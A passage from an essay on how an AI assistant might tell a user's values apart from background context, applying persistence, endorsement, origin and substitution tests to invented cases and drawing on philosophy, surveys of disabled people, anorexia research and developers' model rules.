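| Should she let her ex-husband bring Leila up in exchange for the house? | Object | Treat bringing Leila up as part of what makes Nadia's life good |

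The assistant might have steered her donation towards air filters for Leila's school if it had stored parenthood as a value, or compared the price of the house with the cost of childcare if it had stored parenthood as context.

### Causes

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that economists sometimes mistake causes for objects. He imagines a person who wants comfort (c) and excitement (e), and who cares more about comfort as their age (t) increases:

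U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

If this person has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.81 at age 30 and 3.97 at age 70. This increase doesn't show that they like getting older. If we divide the formula by t/100, it ranks mixes of comfort and excitement the same way at each age, but its value falls from 12.70 at age 30 to 5.68 at age 70. So we can't infer from the person's choices between comfort and excitement which age they would rather be. Broome puts a semicolon before t to mark it as a cause, and he warns against reading the semicolon as a comma.

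Broome finds this mistake in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In his simplified version of the model, past whisky makes present whisky count for more, so more past drinking raises the drinker's score. Yaari treated a higher score as better for the drinker, but a formula in which the same past drinking lowers the score would be equally accurate. An assistant that maximised the first formula would have a reason to get its users addicted.

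A cause explains why the user has the standard v, but it has no place of its own in the two-place model. The assistant can use the cause as evidence when it has to guess v. Once Nadia has said that she wants to cut air pollution as much as possible, the assistant doesn't need to know what first made her care.

An attribute can be both the cause of a want and its object. Six years of raising Leila have made Nadia want to continue, and raising Leila is still what she wants. The origin test doesn't account for this when it counts Yusuf's upbringing as a reason to doubt that keeping halal is one of his ends.

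To check whether parenthood is only a cause of Nadia's concern about air pollution, the assistant can ask whether she would want cleaner air even in a life without children. She should answer by what she cares about now, because she is choosing a charity now, even though she might never have thought about pollution if she had no children. Similarly, Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, though he knows that as a financial adviser he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now. He can't avoid using his present values to compare the two lives.

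### Conditions

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue in "Desires" (2008) that every desire has an object and a condition. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, explains that the condition of an ordinary unconditional desire is trivially true. When a condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. The post gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if you still feel like it, which is what Parfit calls a desire conditional on its own persistence. If you no longer feel like it, you lose nothing by going without.

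Nadia's wish to be home by seven works like this:

| | Leila is at home | Leila is staying with her father |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia is home by seven | Satisfied | Cancelled |
| Nadia is still at work | Frustrated | Cancelled |

Making the condition part of what Nadia wants would give the wrong results. If she wanted "either Leila is away or I'm home by seven", sending Leila to boarding school would satisfy her wish. If she wanted "Leila is at home and I'm home by seven", every night Leila spent with her father would frustrate Nadia's wish.

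Much ordinary context is conditional. The user with a peanut allergy wants a peanut-free dinner only while they are allergic. But some values are conditional too. The user who spent Sundays with a frail mother had a duty that lapsed when she died. The persistence test misclassified that duty because it doesn't distinguish a wish that has lapsed from one that was never an end in itself.

*theorizing about desire* (2008), another blog post, describes an objection from the philosopher Liz Harman, who suggests that many apparently conditional desires are unconditional ones that the person hasn't thought through. A child who wants to be a fireman, for example, assumes they will still want this as an adult. The post replies that treating the desire as conditional explains why someone who grows out of it is no worse off for having another job. That seems right about the child, but Harman's point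 is a good warning for an assistant. A user who wants to buy a flat near the office may not have considered what they would want if the office closed. In that case the assistant would have to ask, because the user has not settled on a condition.

Knowing the condition under which a user wants something also doesn't tell us whether they want it as an end. The care worker wants marked-down food only if she is short of money, much as the other user wanted to spend Sundays with their mother only while she needed it. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what each person would accept instead.

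### The substitution question

The substitution question is whether an attribute would still matter to the user if they could get what it is for in another way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name what the user has asked for and the attribute involved.
2. Ask what further end the attribute serves.
3. Suppose that the user could secure that end fully in some other way.
4. Ask whether the attribute would still matter. If not, it was only a means.
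5. If it would, ask what the user would miss, and repeat the procedure for each answer until the user has no further end to give.

By this procedure, buying marked-down food was a means for the care worker if she would stop once her employer paid for her food. Spending Sundays with the frail mother was an end, because the user would not have accepted a paid companion as a substitute.

Helen asks an assistant for a flat near St Mark's, her local church. Her request is compatible with several reasons:

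| Why Helen wants to live near St Mark's | Substitute she would accept | Where the assistant should look |
|---|---|---|
| She sings in its choir | An equally good choir at the town hall | Near St Mark's or the town hall |
| She goes there to worship | Another church of the same denomination | Near any such church |
| She wants to be part of this particular congregation | None | Near St Mark's |

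In the first two rows, St Mark's is a means. But this doesn't show that religion is a means for the Helen who worships there, so the assistant has to ask the same question about worship. If she goes only to feel calm, a meditation class might do as well. If she would find that suggestion absurd, worship is probably an end.

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, describes a similar interview that asks people how they would feel if they could get an activity's benefits by magic, or if a clone could do the activity for them. A driver who watches the road to avoid crashing would happily let a machine do it. Someone who is honest with friends because honesty is part of friendship wouldn't want a clone to be honest for them. Edelman calls the driver's judgement instrumental and the honest person's constitutive, meaning that the activity is part of the benefit and not merely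 a way to get it.

Edelman suggests two further signs of whether something is instrumental or constitutive. People tend to give a few reasons that point to one result when it is instrumental, and many loosely connected reasons when it is constitutive. They also keep an eye on whether an instrumental activity is working, but give a constitutive one their whole attention. He reports that these signs almost always occur together. He gives no figures, and the draft's appendix has a heading for an interview transcript but no transcript.

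### Attentional policies and thick models of value

A later project, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), built a chatbot interview around this distinction. It defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend wants it to be open and to allow for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

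Attentional policies are the things a person looks for when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person considers paying attention to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of situation. A value in this sense is more specific than a word like "honesty", since one honest person may look for ways their words could mislead, while another looks for chances to admit doubt.

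Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant discussed how ChatGPT should answer one of three contentious questions, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them about their past choices, or about people they admired, and what they or those people had paid attention to. The developers had instructed it to check that the resulting policies were constitutive. The chatbot then wrote a short "values card", which participants could edit.

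The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process, which typically took 15 minutes. *Our Tech*, the developers' description of the chatbot, says the chatbot double-checks that it isn't putting values into people's minds. But none of this shows whether the chatbot sorted instrumental and constitutive policies correctly. To test this, researchers could offer participants real substitutes and see which ones they accept. The choice blindness experiments suggest that satisfaction with a card is weaker evidence.

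One published conversation also shows why conditions matter. A participant approved a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, but "only with fellow Christians", because encouraging anyone to follow a different religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card, whose wording doesn't mention this restriction. For a Muslim user, the card therefore recommends what she objected to. *Hybrid*, a prompt for an assistant that revises its own list of values, has an instruction that would help here. When a value is right only in some circumstances, the assistant should split it in two and state when each part applies.

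*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, calls for "thick models of value", which would limit what can count as a value without deciding which values anyone should hold. These models would separate values from fads, addictions and the effects of social pressure. The paper objects that a ranking of preferences can't record that someone wants one thing "as part of" another or "in order to" get it. An assistant that recorded these relations could note that Helen wants to live near St Mark's in order to sing, and that she sings as part of worship. It could then treat a secular choir as a poor substitute. The paper gives examples of the approach but describes it as "still mostly theoretical".

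The substitution question works well for many fads and social pressures. If a user wants an expensive watch because everyone at work has one, but would lose interest once their colleagues respected them without it, the watch was a means. Addiction is harder to classify. A man who bets on horses every Saturday may have a dozen reasons, think about nothing else during the races and refuse to let software place his bets. He shows all of Edelman's signs, whether betting is a hobby he loves or a compulsion he hates. The definition in Klingefjord and colleagues can distinguish the hobby from the compulsion, but only because it includes whether he considers betting part of living well. This criterion is close to Frankfurt's question about whether a person sides with a desire.

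These models also exclude mere tastes, such as a dislike of coriander. Excluding that dislike would be a mistake in a meal plan. The substitution question gives the better answer, because the user doesn't avoid coriander for the sake of anything else.

### Problems with substitutes

Like the persistence test, the substitution question is counterfactual, so people may answer it wrongly. But an assistant can often avoid the hypothetical by making a real offer. It can tell Helen about a flat near the town hall choir that costs £200 a month less and see whether she wants to view it, so she doesn't have to predict what she would be like in ten years or with a fortune.

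Her refusal doesn't prove that St Mark's matters to her in itself. She may doubt that the town hall choir is any good, or suspect that it will close next year. In that case she hasn't accepted the supposition that she could achieve the same end elsewhere. The assistant should ask why she refused.

The answer also depends on how we describe the end. If the assistant describes it as "singing in a choir", Helen may turn down the town hall because the acoustics are poor and her friends sing at St Mark's. The church would look like an end when it is a means to several things. If the whole choir moved to a hall with equally good acoustics, she might happily follow. But if we describe the end as "singing at St Mark's", no other building could provide it, so the question becomes useless. This resembles the choice of circumstances in the persistence test, except that Helen can make the choice herself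 by listing what she would miss. If her list still includes St Mark's after she has named the singing, the friends and the acoustics, the church matters to her in itself.

Someone could object that Helen wants all these things for the satisfaction they bring, so everything except satisfaction is a means. The assistant can test this too, by asking her whether she would still go to church if a pill gave her the same satisfaction. If she would, satisfaction isn't all she wants.

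Many concerns are both means and ends. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of the ideas behind the interviews, describes a person who is honest with a friend on Monday to get something off their chest. The conversation goes so well that by Tuesday they can't imagine a good life without honesty between friends. The draft expresses doubt that instrumental and intrinsic values "can be systematically separated" and proposes asking whether the benefits are focused or diffuse.

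We can sometimes measure how much of a concern remains when the person is offered a substitute. Suppose Helen would pay £200 a month extra to live near St Mark's, where she both sings and worships, rather than in a cheaper flat where she could do neither. If she could sing equally well near the cheaper flat but not worship there, she would still pay £180 extra for St Mark's. If she could worship equally well near the cheaper flat but not sing there, she would pay £80 extra. So singing is worth £80 to her when she can also worship but only £20 when she can't, because she mostly values singing as part of worship. This means the £200 can't be divided into a fixed amount for singing and a fixed amount for worship. Helen may also refuse to put a price on worship, which is a fairly good sign that she doesn't value it only as a means to something else.

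When someone chooses under pressure, something they want for its own sake can look like only a means. Edelman describes Janet, who believes in taking responsibility for her family and takes a miserable job because her children won't eat otherwise. To tell whether her values guided the choice, he would look at the options she considered. They did if she considered many ways of taking responsibility. If she was looking for any job that would feed the family, he says the choice shows more about her tough situation than about her values. He is right that Janet doesn't want this job for its own sake. But if someone else fed her children, she would still want them fed, even though she would quit. An assistant that discounted the whole choice as evidence of her values would underestimate how much she cares about her children.

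### How wide the request is

The role test doesn't remove the boundary problem, but makes it easier by limiting it to a particular request. To find Helen a flat, the assistant only has to learn which substitutes she would accept, and it can leave open whether religion in general is context or value for her. It is still difficult to decide how much of the user's life to take into account.

In Nadia's request for a job, being a parent is a condition of her wish to be home by seven, so sending Leila to boarding school would remove the wish and free Nadia to work late. An assistant that aimed only to avoid frustrating the wish would have no reason to prefer a job that finishes at five to boarding school. It can see what is wrong with this only if it knows that Nadia also wants to bring Leila up, which she didn't mention when she asked about jobs. Before an assistant changes a condition, it therefore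 has to check whether the condition is something the user also wants, and that takes knowledge from outside the request.

An assistant with a memory also has to keep a record between requests, because asking Helen about worship every time would soon annoy her. The record can include the reason for an attribute, such as "wants to live near St Mark's in order to sing there". But when she later asks for a restaurant for Sunday lunch, that note doesn't show whether she would skip a service to get a table.

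Some evidence suggests that values people express in one situation are useful in another. Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant values that people had given for the participant's chosen question and for the other two questions. Participants picked both kinds as wise to apply about equally often (38.2% and 38.3%). But they saw only values similar in theme to their own, and they were deciding how a chatbot should answer someone else. The result doesn't show that a reason Helen gives when looking for a flat will still hold when she plans lunch.

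The role test helps least when the user is reconsidering an end. If Helen asks whether she should stop going to church, the assistant can find out whether worship is a means to calm or company and, if it is, suggest other ways to get them. If worship is an end for her, no substitute will answer her question, because she already knows she wants to worship and is asking whether she should.

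## Verdicts of the tests on ten hard cases

All four tests depend on details of a person's life, so comparing them requires fixed people with fixed requests. These ten are invented, apart from details borrowed from real cases:

1. Anna has a peanut allergy and wants a week of dinners.
2. Yusuf, raised Muslim, keeps halal and wants a week of dinners.
3. Daniel became a vegan at 28 because he thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. He wants a week of dinners.
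4. Maureen grew up hungry. She now has a comfortable pension but still buys marked-down food, and she wants a shopping list.
5. Gareth avoids gluten because he wrongly believes that it damages everybody's gut. He wants a week of dinners.
6. Carol supports the party her parents supported. She asks what a new housing bill would do to rents.
7. Sam was born deaf into a family that signs. He calls himself Deaf, with a capital D, because he belongs to a community with its own language and culture. He wants to find a history lecture.
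8. Ellie is severely ill with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict their food to a dangerous degree. She wants a week of dinners.
9. Joan does all the housework and eats after everyone else, as her mother did. She wants a cleaning schedule that fits around her job.
10. Martin gave up his job to look after his father full-time. He wants paid work that he can do from his father's house.

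Each test also needs a fixed wording. For persistence, we ask whether the user would keep the attribute if offered a realistic alternative, such as a safe cure for Anna or a good paid carer for Martin's father. For endorsement, we ask the user, before any argument starts, whether they would be glad to lose the attribute if the reasons were good. For origin, we ask whether the user chose the attribute. For role, we classify the attribute as a value if the user wants it as an end in this request, and as context if it is only a cause, a condition or a means.

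| Case | Persistence | Endorsement | Origin | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's peanut allergy | Context | Context | Context | Context |
| Yusuf's halal diet | Value: he ignores cheaper meat | Value: he doesn't want to lose it | Context: his family raised him to it | Value: it is part of a good dinner |
| Daniel's veganism | Value | Value | Value | Value |
| Maureen's thrift | Value: she has money and still saves | Undetermined: she would gladly lose the worry but not the dislike of waste | Context: poverty taught it to her | Value: she minds waste even when food is free |
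| Gareth's avoidance of gluten | Value: he turns down free bread | Context: he misses bread | Value: he decided to stop | Context: it is a means to health |
| Carol's party loyalty | Value: she stays when a rival party suits her better | Value: she doesn't want to be won over | Context: she got it from her parents | Context: it only explains her interest in the bill |
| Sam's Deafness | Value: he refuses a reliable treatment | Value: he is glad to be Deaf | Context: he was born deaf | Context: he needs captions only because he can't hear |
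| Ellie's food restriction | Value: she refuses food and help | Value: she doesn't want anyone to change her mind | Context: she is ill | Undetermined: it may be a means to feeling calm, or an end by now |
| Joan's household role | Undetermined: nobody has ever offered to share the work | Value: she would be ashamed to give it up | Context: she grew up with it | Context: she needs the schedule only because nobody helps |
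| Martin's care of his father | Value: he turns down the paid carer | Value: he doesn't want to be talked out of it | Undetermined: he chose to help but not the need for help | Value: he accepts no substitute |

These are reasoned classifications, not data. Someone else could fill in several cells differently, and the counts below describe only this table.

The persistence, endorsement and origin tests agree on two of the ten cases, Anna's allergy and Daniel's veganism. These are the agreements between pairs:

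| Pair | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts | One undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and endorsement | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence and origin | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Endorsement and origin | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Two tests can agree on a verdict and still be wrong. The persistence and origin tests both classify Gareth's avoidance of gluten as a value, but for unrelated reasons. The persistence test does so because an offer of free bread wouldn't change his false belief about gluten, and the origin test does so because he decided for himself to stop eating it. The role test agrees with each of the other tests on five of the ten cases, but that number would change if the users' requests were different.

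### What happens when the wording changes

Each test has at least one other reasonable wording. For the role test, this means giving everyone a different request.

| Test | New wording | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Would the user keep the attribute if the problem it deals with went away? | Veganism, gluten and care of a parent become context, and anorexia becomes undetermined |
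| Endorsement | Once persuaded, would the user be glad? | Everything except the allergy and gluten changes, and all ten are now context |
| Origin | Could the user give it up now? | The halal diet, thrift, party loyalty and care of a parent become value, and the household role becomes undetermined |
| Role | The user asks, "Should I give this up?" | Party loyalty and Deafness become value, and the household role becomes undetermined |

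Twenty of the 40 verdicts change. The new wording of the persistence test corrects the mistake about Gareth, who would eat bread if gluten posed no danger. But it also classifies Daniel's veganism as context, because he would eat meat grown from cells without harming an animal, and Martin's care for his father as context, because he would stop if his father recovered.

The three tests also now agree only about the allergy. Persistence and origin now agree most often, on five cases if we count Joan's, which both leave undetermined. Persistence and endorsement agree on four cases, and endorsement and origin on three. So the original table gives little reason to think that persistence and endorsement measure the same thing.

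### Deafness and the magic pill

The verdict that Sam would refuse a treatment rests on a stipulation about Sam, but there is some evidence on how many disabled people would refuse a cure. *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists* (Hahn and Belt, 2004) reports a survey of 156 members of ADAPT, an American disability rights group known for civil disobedience, at protests in 1995 and 1998. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would not want a cure even if they could take "a magic pill", which is almost exactly the persistence test. Forty-seven percent agreed, 45% disagreed and 8% were neutral.

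Hahn and Belt found that the best predictor of refusal was how far people affirmed their disability as part of who they were, for example by saying they were glad to be a person with a disability. Moving from the bottom to the top of this scale added about 3.5 points of agreement. Feeling attached to other disabled people made no reliable difference once the model included this personal affirmation. The model explained about a quarter of the variation in answers.

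People who became disabled as adults were also about 0.7 points more willing to be cured than people disabled since childhood. This is awkward for the origin test because the people with the least opportunity to choose their disability were the most likely to want to keep it. Hahn and Belt considered whether long experience of failed treatments had made them distrust doctors, but their data didn't support that explanation.

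The results need care when applied to Sam. ADAPT's members were activists who risked arrest for their cause, and Hahn and Belt did not record their types of disability, so we don't know how many were deaf. The survey also measured attitudes towards an imaginary pill. Hahn and Belt cite earlier surveys by Weinberg in support, but describe the findings inconsistently, as a majority against a cure in one place and an even split in another.

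"A 'Cure' for Down Syndrome: What Do Parents Want?" (Inglis et al., 2014) reports a survey of 101 Canadian parents of people with Down syndrome. Sixty-one percent viewed the possibility of reversing the intellectual disability positively, but only 41% said they would cure their child of Down syndrome, while 27% would not and 32% were unsure. Their children may have answered differently, but the results suggest that the description of a cure can matter, because people can want to remove a limitation without wanting to remove the condition they associate with it.

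Real choices are hard to interpret too. Some deaf people refuse cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, because they fear losing sign language and Deaf culture. But implants often give adults who have been deaf from birth only a limited understanding of speech. An adult who refused one for that reason wouldn't be showing what they would do about a better treatment.

#### Does the testimony reflect adaptation?

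Someone could accept that Sam would refuse a cure and still say he has merely adapted to deafness, as the fox adapted to having no grapes. Disabled people often rate their lives about as highly as other people do. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, explains that we can trust these ratings because disabled people know what their lives are like, or distrust them because their circumstances have shaped their judgement. She warns that ignoring the testimony of a group that already suffers injustice may be a further injustice.

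The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach leads to distrust. Nussbaum's list of central goods includes bodily health, and Barnes argues that, by this standard, physical disability counts as lacking one or more of the goods. A disabled person who is content would therefore be content with less than they should want, and their preference would count as adaptive. Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) identifies a possible circle. Nussbaum wants the list to emerge from agreement among people with reliable preferences, but on her approach preferences seem to be reliable only if they fit the list.

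Begon thinks Barnes's criticism goes too far. She distinguishes whether a person's preference is a poor guide to their own well-being, as the fox's is, from whether it is a poor guide to what society owes people. Calling a preference "adaptive" confuses the two questions. Sam may be entirely right that he doesn't need to hear, but his contentment would be a bad reason for a university to stop paying for captions.

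An assistant finding a lecture or explaining a treatment mostly needs an answer to the question about well-being. Begon adds that a person's choices, satisfaction and statements about what they would prefer in other circumstances can differ in reliability. The assistant can apply this by asking Sam what he would lose if he could hear. If he talks about his language, friends and marriage to another signer, he is describing ends that a cure might disrupt, and the assistant learns more than if he says only that hearing people seem no happier.

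Whether people like Sam have adapted in the troubling sense is still an open question. Early disability could produce a deep and sound attachment to a way of life or make the alternative hard to imagine, and Hahn and Belt's finding about age fits both explanations. But the survey does rule out classifying Deafness, or any other disability, from the attribute alone, because nearly half of even the activists who were proud enough to protest wanted the pill.

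### Anorexia and the self

Ellie's case looks much like Sam's in the table. Both refuse a treatment and reject attempts to talk them out of what they have. Evans's *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* describes anorexia as egosyntonic, meaning that patients reflectively endorse their symptoms. If Ellie does, the endorsement test has to count her restriction as a value.

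The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues have interviewed patients about this in several studies. For *Anorexia nervosa and personal identity* (2003), Tan, Hope and Stewart spoke to patients and their parents. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* (2026) reports that patients described the disorder as "an entity inside of themselves". Some found this entity alien, while others struggled with the idea of recovering from something that had become part of who they were.

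Tan, Hope and colleagues then studied how patients decide about treatment by interviewing ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents (*Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, 2006). They concluded that anorexia can impair a patient's competence to refuse treatment by changing what the patient values, even if the patient understands the facts. Correcting false beliefs is enough for Gareth, but it may not be enough for Ellie because she may already know how ill she is.

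In a larger study, *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had or had recently had anorexia. All of them thought that doctors should treat a patient against her will if her life was in danger. Many had resisted treatment themselves but were later grateful for it. One said that a year earlier she would have refused treatment, and that she now hated to think people might have left her alone because she said no.

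Gratitude after treatment deserves little weight because it is approval after the fact. What patients felt while they were ill is stronger evidence. According to The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), almost all of the 29 women brought up an authentic self without being asked about identity. Many saw the illness as separate from that self, and some described a struggle between the two. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* quotes an interviewee who described a "little voice deep down inside" that wanted treatment and something much louder that refused it.

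This is closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict than to Sam, but it isn't true of every patient. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (2021) found that patients' views ranged from seeing anorexia as their whole identity to seeing it as something foreign. A patient could hold different views at once, and the views could change during the illness. In interviews reported in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me* (2026), one young woman said of the illness that "it was all of me". *‘In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit.’* (2022), a review of interview studies, reports that nearly all the studies linked anorexia to identity in some way. Restriction that began as a way to gain confidence or relieve anxiety often became an identity of its own. The role test therefore can't give Ellie a single verdict for the whole course of her illness.

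Talk of a separate self also calls for caution, because some therapies for anorexia teach patients to think of the illness as something outside them, to make it easier to fight. Most people in these studies had been in treatment, so some may have learned this description from their clinicians. It may still be true or helpful, but it isn't wholly independent evidence about what a patient valued before treatment.

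Most clinicians believe the refusal isn't really the patient's own. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), 72% of psychiatrists agreed that refusing treatment does not fully reflect a patient's true wishes or personality. They may be right, and they have seen many patients recover. But people tend to see the true self in whatever behaviour they think is good, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the Prindle Institute, Tan argues more explicitly that the value a patient places on thinness belongs to the disorder and not to the person.

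Tan's argument would settle Ellie's verdict only once we could tell which values belong to a disorder. *The ability to value* (2024) objects to judging this by the content of the values, because clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct. It points instead to patients who want very much to be thin and also don't want to die. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) similarly argues that strong anxiety produces inner conflict in these patients, which makes their preferences and beliefs unstable. An observer can look for instability without first deciding that thinness is a bad thing to want. This test would miss a patient whose wish to restrict food was steady.

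An assistant shouldn't plan dinners around Ellie's restriction under any of these views, because the plan could help to kill her whether the restriction is context or value. The assistant should tell her it is worried and help her reach medical care. The women whom Tan and colleagues interviewed in 2010 give some guidance on how to do this. The quality of their relationships with parents and professionals mattered most to them, more than whether they had been free to choose. Most also thought that full recovery needed some cooperation from the patient, so trying to argue Ellie out of her illness in one conversation is unlikely to do much good.

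### Party loyalty from parents

Carol's loyalty came from her parents and has outlasted many changes in her life. In "The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child" (1968), Jennings and Niemi compared American students in their last year of high school with their parents. About 59% of the students shared their parents' broad affiliation (Democrat, Republican or independent), and only 7% identified with the opposite party.

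More recent work gives children a larger part in the process. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in "Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification", found that more than half of American children either misperceive their parents' party or reject it. If a daughter wrongly thinks her mother is a Democrat and becomes one to be like her, it is hard to say whether her family imposed that loyalty, since her mother never had it. The origin test's verdict on Carol is clear only because we stipulated that her parents supported the party and that she followed them.

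Party loyalty can be more durable than the principles that might seem to justify it. Goren (2005), in "Party Identification and Core Political Values", used surveys of the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Their party identification was more stable than their support for equal opportunity, limited government or moral tolerance. It also influenced their support for those principles over time, with no reliable influence in the other direction. If we identified values by persistence alone, party loyalty would therefore qualify more readily than support for equal opportunity.

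But many people have left a party they inherited. White Southerners in the United States were overwhelmingly Democrats for generations after the Civil War, then many left as the party came to support civil rights for Black Americans. In "Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?", Kuziemko and Washington (2018) found that racially conservative whites accounted for the entire decline in Democratic identification among white Southerners between 1958 and 1980, and that rising incomes explained essentially none of it.

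A persistence test would have classified these voters' loyalty to the Democrats as a value if it varied income, but as context, for those who left, if it varied the party's position on race. The second result is more informative about what they wanted, because the loyalty of those who left depended on the party defending a racial order they cared about more. Classifying their loyalty as a means doesn't make the end admirable.

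An assistant could ask Carol whether she would stay if her party and its rival exchanged policies. If she would leave, the party is a means to the policies. If she would stay because her friends and family belong to it, or because she thinks of herself as one of its people, membership is at least partly an end. Her prediction may be wrong, as Geoffrey Cohen's "Party over Policy" (2003) suggests. In its experiments, people who learned which party backed a welfare policy tended to support their own party's side, whether the policy was generous or strict, and they thought they were responding to its content.

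That finding also supports the role test's verdict on Carol's actual question, which was how the housing bill would affect rents. Her party loyalty probably explains why the bill interests her, and may affect which answer she hopes for, but it doesn't change the bill's effect on rents. If the assistant treated her loyalty as part of the standard for a good answer, it would tell her what her party says about the bill and leave her worse informed. If she asked where to volunteer before an election, the assistant should give her loyalty weight.

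### Combining the tests

Each test makes mistakes, and the simplest way to check them against one another is to accept a verdict only if persistence, endorsement and origin all agree. This rule decides two cases and leaves eight undetermined, including Yusuf's halal diet. If the assistant has to act anyway and treats everything undetermined as context, it will suggest a cheaper butcher to Yusuf, because this approach protects only values that people have chosen.

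A majority rule decides more cases. It gives a verdict of value for Yusuf, Daniel, Gareth, Carol, Sam, Ellie and Martin, a verdict of context for Anna, and no verdict for Maureen or Joan. The verdict on Gareth is plainly wrong. Only the endorsement test detects that he avoids gluten because of a mistake, and the other two tests outvote it. Adding the role test's vote makes his case a tie.

We could instead put the tests in order and move to the next one only when a test is inconclusive. Starting with origin misclassifies Yusuf, and starting with persistence misclassifies Gareth. The best order for these cases is endorsement, persistence, then origin. It classifies Gareth's avoidance of gluten as context and Maureen's thrift as a value, which both seem right. But it also classifies Ellie's restriction and Joan's household role as values because both women defend them.

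Joan's case shows how such a mistake can hide deprivation. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* recounts the economist Amartya Sen's example of a 1944 survey in India, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers. The widows were more often malnourished, but they had grown used to going without. An assistant that treated Joan's acceptance as part of her standard might plan meals in which she gets whatever is left over.

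Khader offers a more respectful reading of the widows. A mother who goes hungry may care more about feeding her children than about her own health, and may be making a rational choice in a situation she can't change. On this reading, feeding the children is an end for her, and going without is something she accepts to achieve it. The assistant can therefore help Joan feed her family well and also make sure the plan includes a full portion for her, without first deciding whether she has adapted.

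No rule based only on the persistence, endorsement and origin tests would solve the problem. The first two tests return value for Yusuf, Carol, Sam and Ellie, and the third returns context. Any such rule gives the same result to cases with the same verdicts, so it must treat Yusuf's diet and Ellie's restriction alike. The role test separates them in this table, but only because its verdict on Ellie is uncertain. If restriction has become an end in itself for her, as it does for some patients, her verdict on that test matches Yusuf's too.

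The verdicts don't distinguish Ellie from Yusuf, so something else has to. Ellie may die and Yusuf won't, which is a good reason not to help with her restriction. But harm doesn't show that the restriction isn't a value, because people also risk their lives for things they undoubtedly value, such as climbing mountains or refusing to renounce a faith. Inner conflict separates many patients from Yusuf, but some patients report none, and he may long for a bacon sandwich. The best candidate is probably impaired judgement. Many of the women in the 2010 study thought that severe illness had left them, or would leave others, unable to decide. An assistant has to determine whether Ellie's judgement is impaired before it can count her endorsement as evidence, and the endorsement test doesn't help with that.

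### Why the tests disagree

The origin test concerns a person's past, the endorsement test concerns their present attitude, and the persistence test concerns what they would do if something changed. Anna was born with an allergy that she doesn't want and would get rid of, while Daniel chose a diet that he approves of and would keep. All three tests classify Anna's allergy as context and Daniel's diet as a value, so the choice of test doesn't matter for these two cases.

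In six of the eight disputed cases, the person acquired the attribute without choosing it and later came to live by it willingly, at least in part. These are the halal diet, the thrift, the party loyalty, the Deafness, the food restriction and the household role. Martin's case is similar, because his father's illness imposed a need that he chose to meet. Gareth's is the reverse, since he chose his diet freely and would be glad to be rid of it.

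The disputed cases are hard because the same history can lead to an attachment that deserves respect or to one that deserves suspicion. Yusuf's parents taught him a faith and Joan's mother taught her to eat last, and both now defend what they learned. Most people would distinguish the two by judging whether the upbringing was fair, what the person gives up for the attribute, and what other lives were open to them. None of the three tests includes those judgements, and people who disagree about religion or marriage will disagree about them too.

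## Running the tests in an AI assistant

Before an assistant can decide whether an attribute is context or value, it has to learn the attribute, store it and notice that it is relevant to the request. Researchers have measured how often language models fail at each step. Developers have also published rules that relate to the distinction, though without using these terms.

### What developers' rules ask for

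OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving mixture of background values and explicit rules. The 2024 version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. An assistant following this default would respect Yusuf's halal diet. But if it took the default literally, it would also leave Gareth's mistake about gluten uncorrected, and plan him a week of gluten-free dinners without telling him that he can eat bread.

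OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an August 2026 revision that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Gareth's case calls for such guidance because his diet rests on a false premise. The 2025 versions already contained a related rule on flattery, under which the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should not change its stance only to agree with the user. That rule fits the role test's result for Carol, who needs the same rent forecast whichever party she supports.

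The Model Spec also ranks instructions by their source. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user and guideline. Yusuf can therefore override a guideline by telling the assistant never to suggest non-halal meat. But developers outrank users, so a supermarket that builds a shopping assistant has more say than its customers over what the assistant recommends.

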